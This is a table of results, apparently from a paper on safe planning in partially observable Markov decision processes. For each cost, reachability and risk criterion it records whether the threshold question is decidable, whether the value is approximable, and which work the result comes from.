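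### Results by criterion

"Derived" marks results that follow from the arguments above rather than from a published theorem about that criterion.

| Criterion | Threshold question | Approximation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost with a known limit per run | Undecidable | Approximable | Madani and colleagues; approximation derived |
| Total of recurring costs of 0 or 1 | Undecidable, even whether it is finite | Not approximable | Derived |
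| Cost of reaching a target, positive or negative | Undecidable | Not approximable | Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) |
| Cost of reaching a target, at least 1 per step | Undecidable | Approximable | Threshold derived; approximation from Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) |
| Discounted cost | Undecidable | Approximable | Madani and colleagues; approximation by a finite horizon |
| Expected long-run share of bad time | Undecidable | Not approximable | Madani and colleagues; approximation derived |
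| Bad states only finitely often | Undecidable | Not approximable | *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*; approximation derived |
| Reaching a goal while avoiding bad states | Undecidable | Not approximable | Junges and colleagues; approximation from the gap theorem |
| Lowest risk when the agent must finish | Undecidable | Not approximable | Derived |
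| Discounted reward under a cap on risk | Undecidable | Approximable if the risk may slightly exceed the cap | Derived |
| Safety of every policy | Undecidable | Not approximable | Bertrand and colleagues |
| Limit on the probability of a bad state at each step | Undecidable | Approximable if bad states are absorbing; otherwise no proof found | Derived |
| Limit on the immediate risk of each action | No proof found | No proof found | – |
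| Avoidance with a choice of observations | Undecidable | Approximable | Derived; expected cost in *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* |
| Avoidance by two or more agents | Undecidable, even for zero risk | Not approximable | Derived |
| Avoidance in quantum POMDPs | Undecidable | No proof found | Derived |
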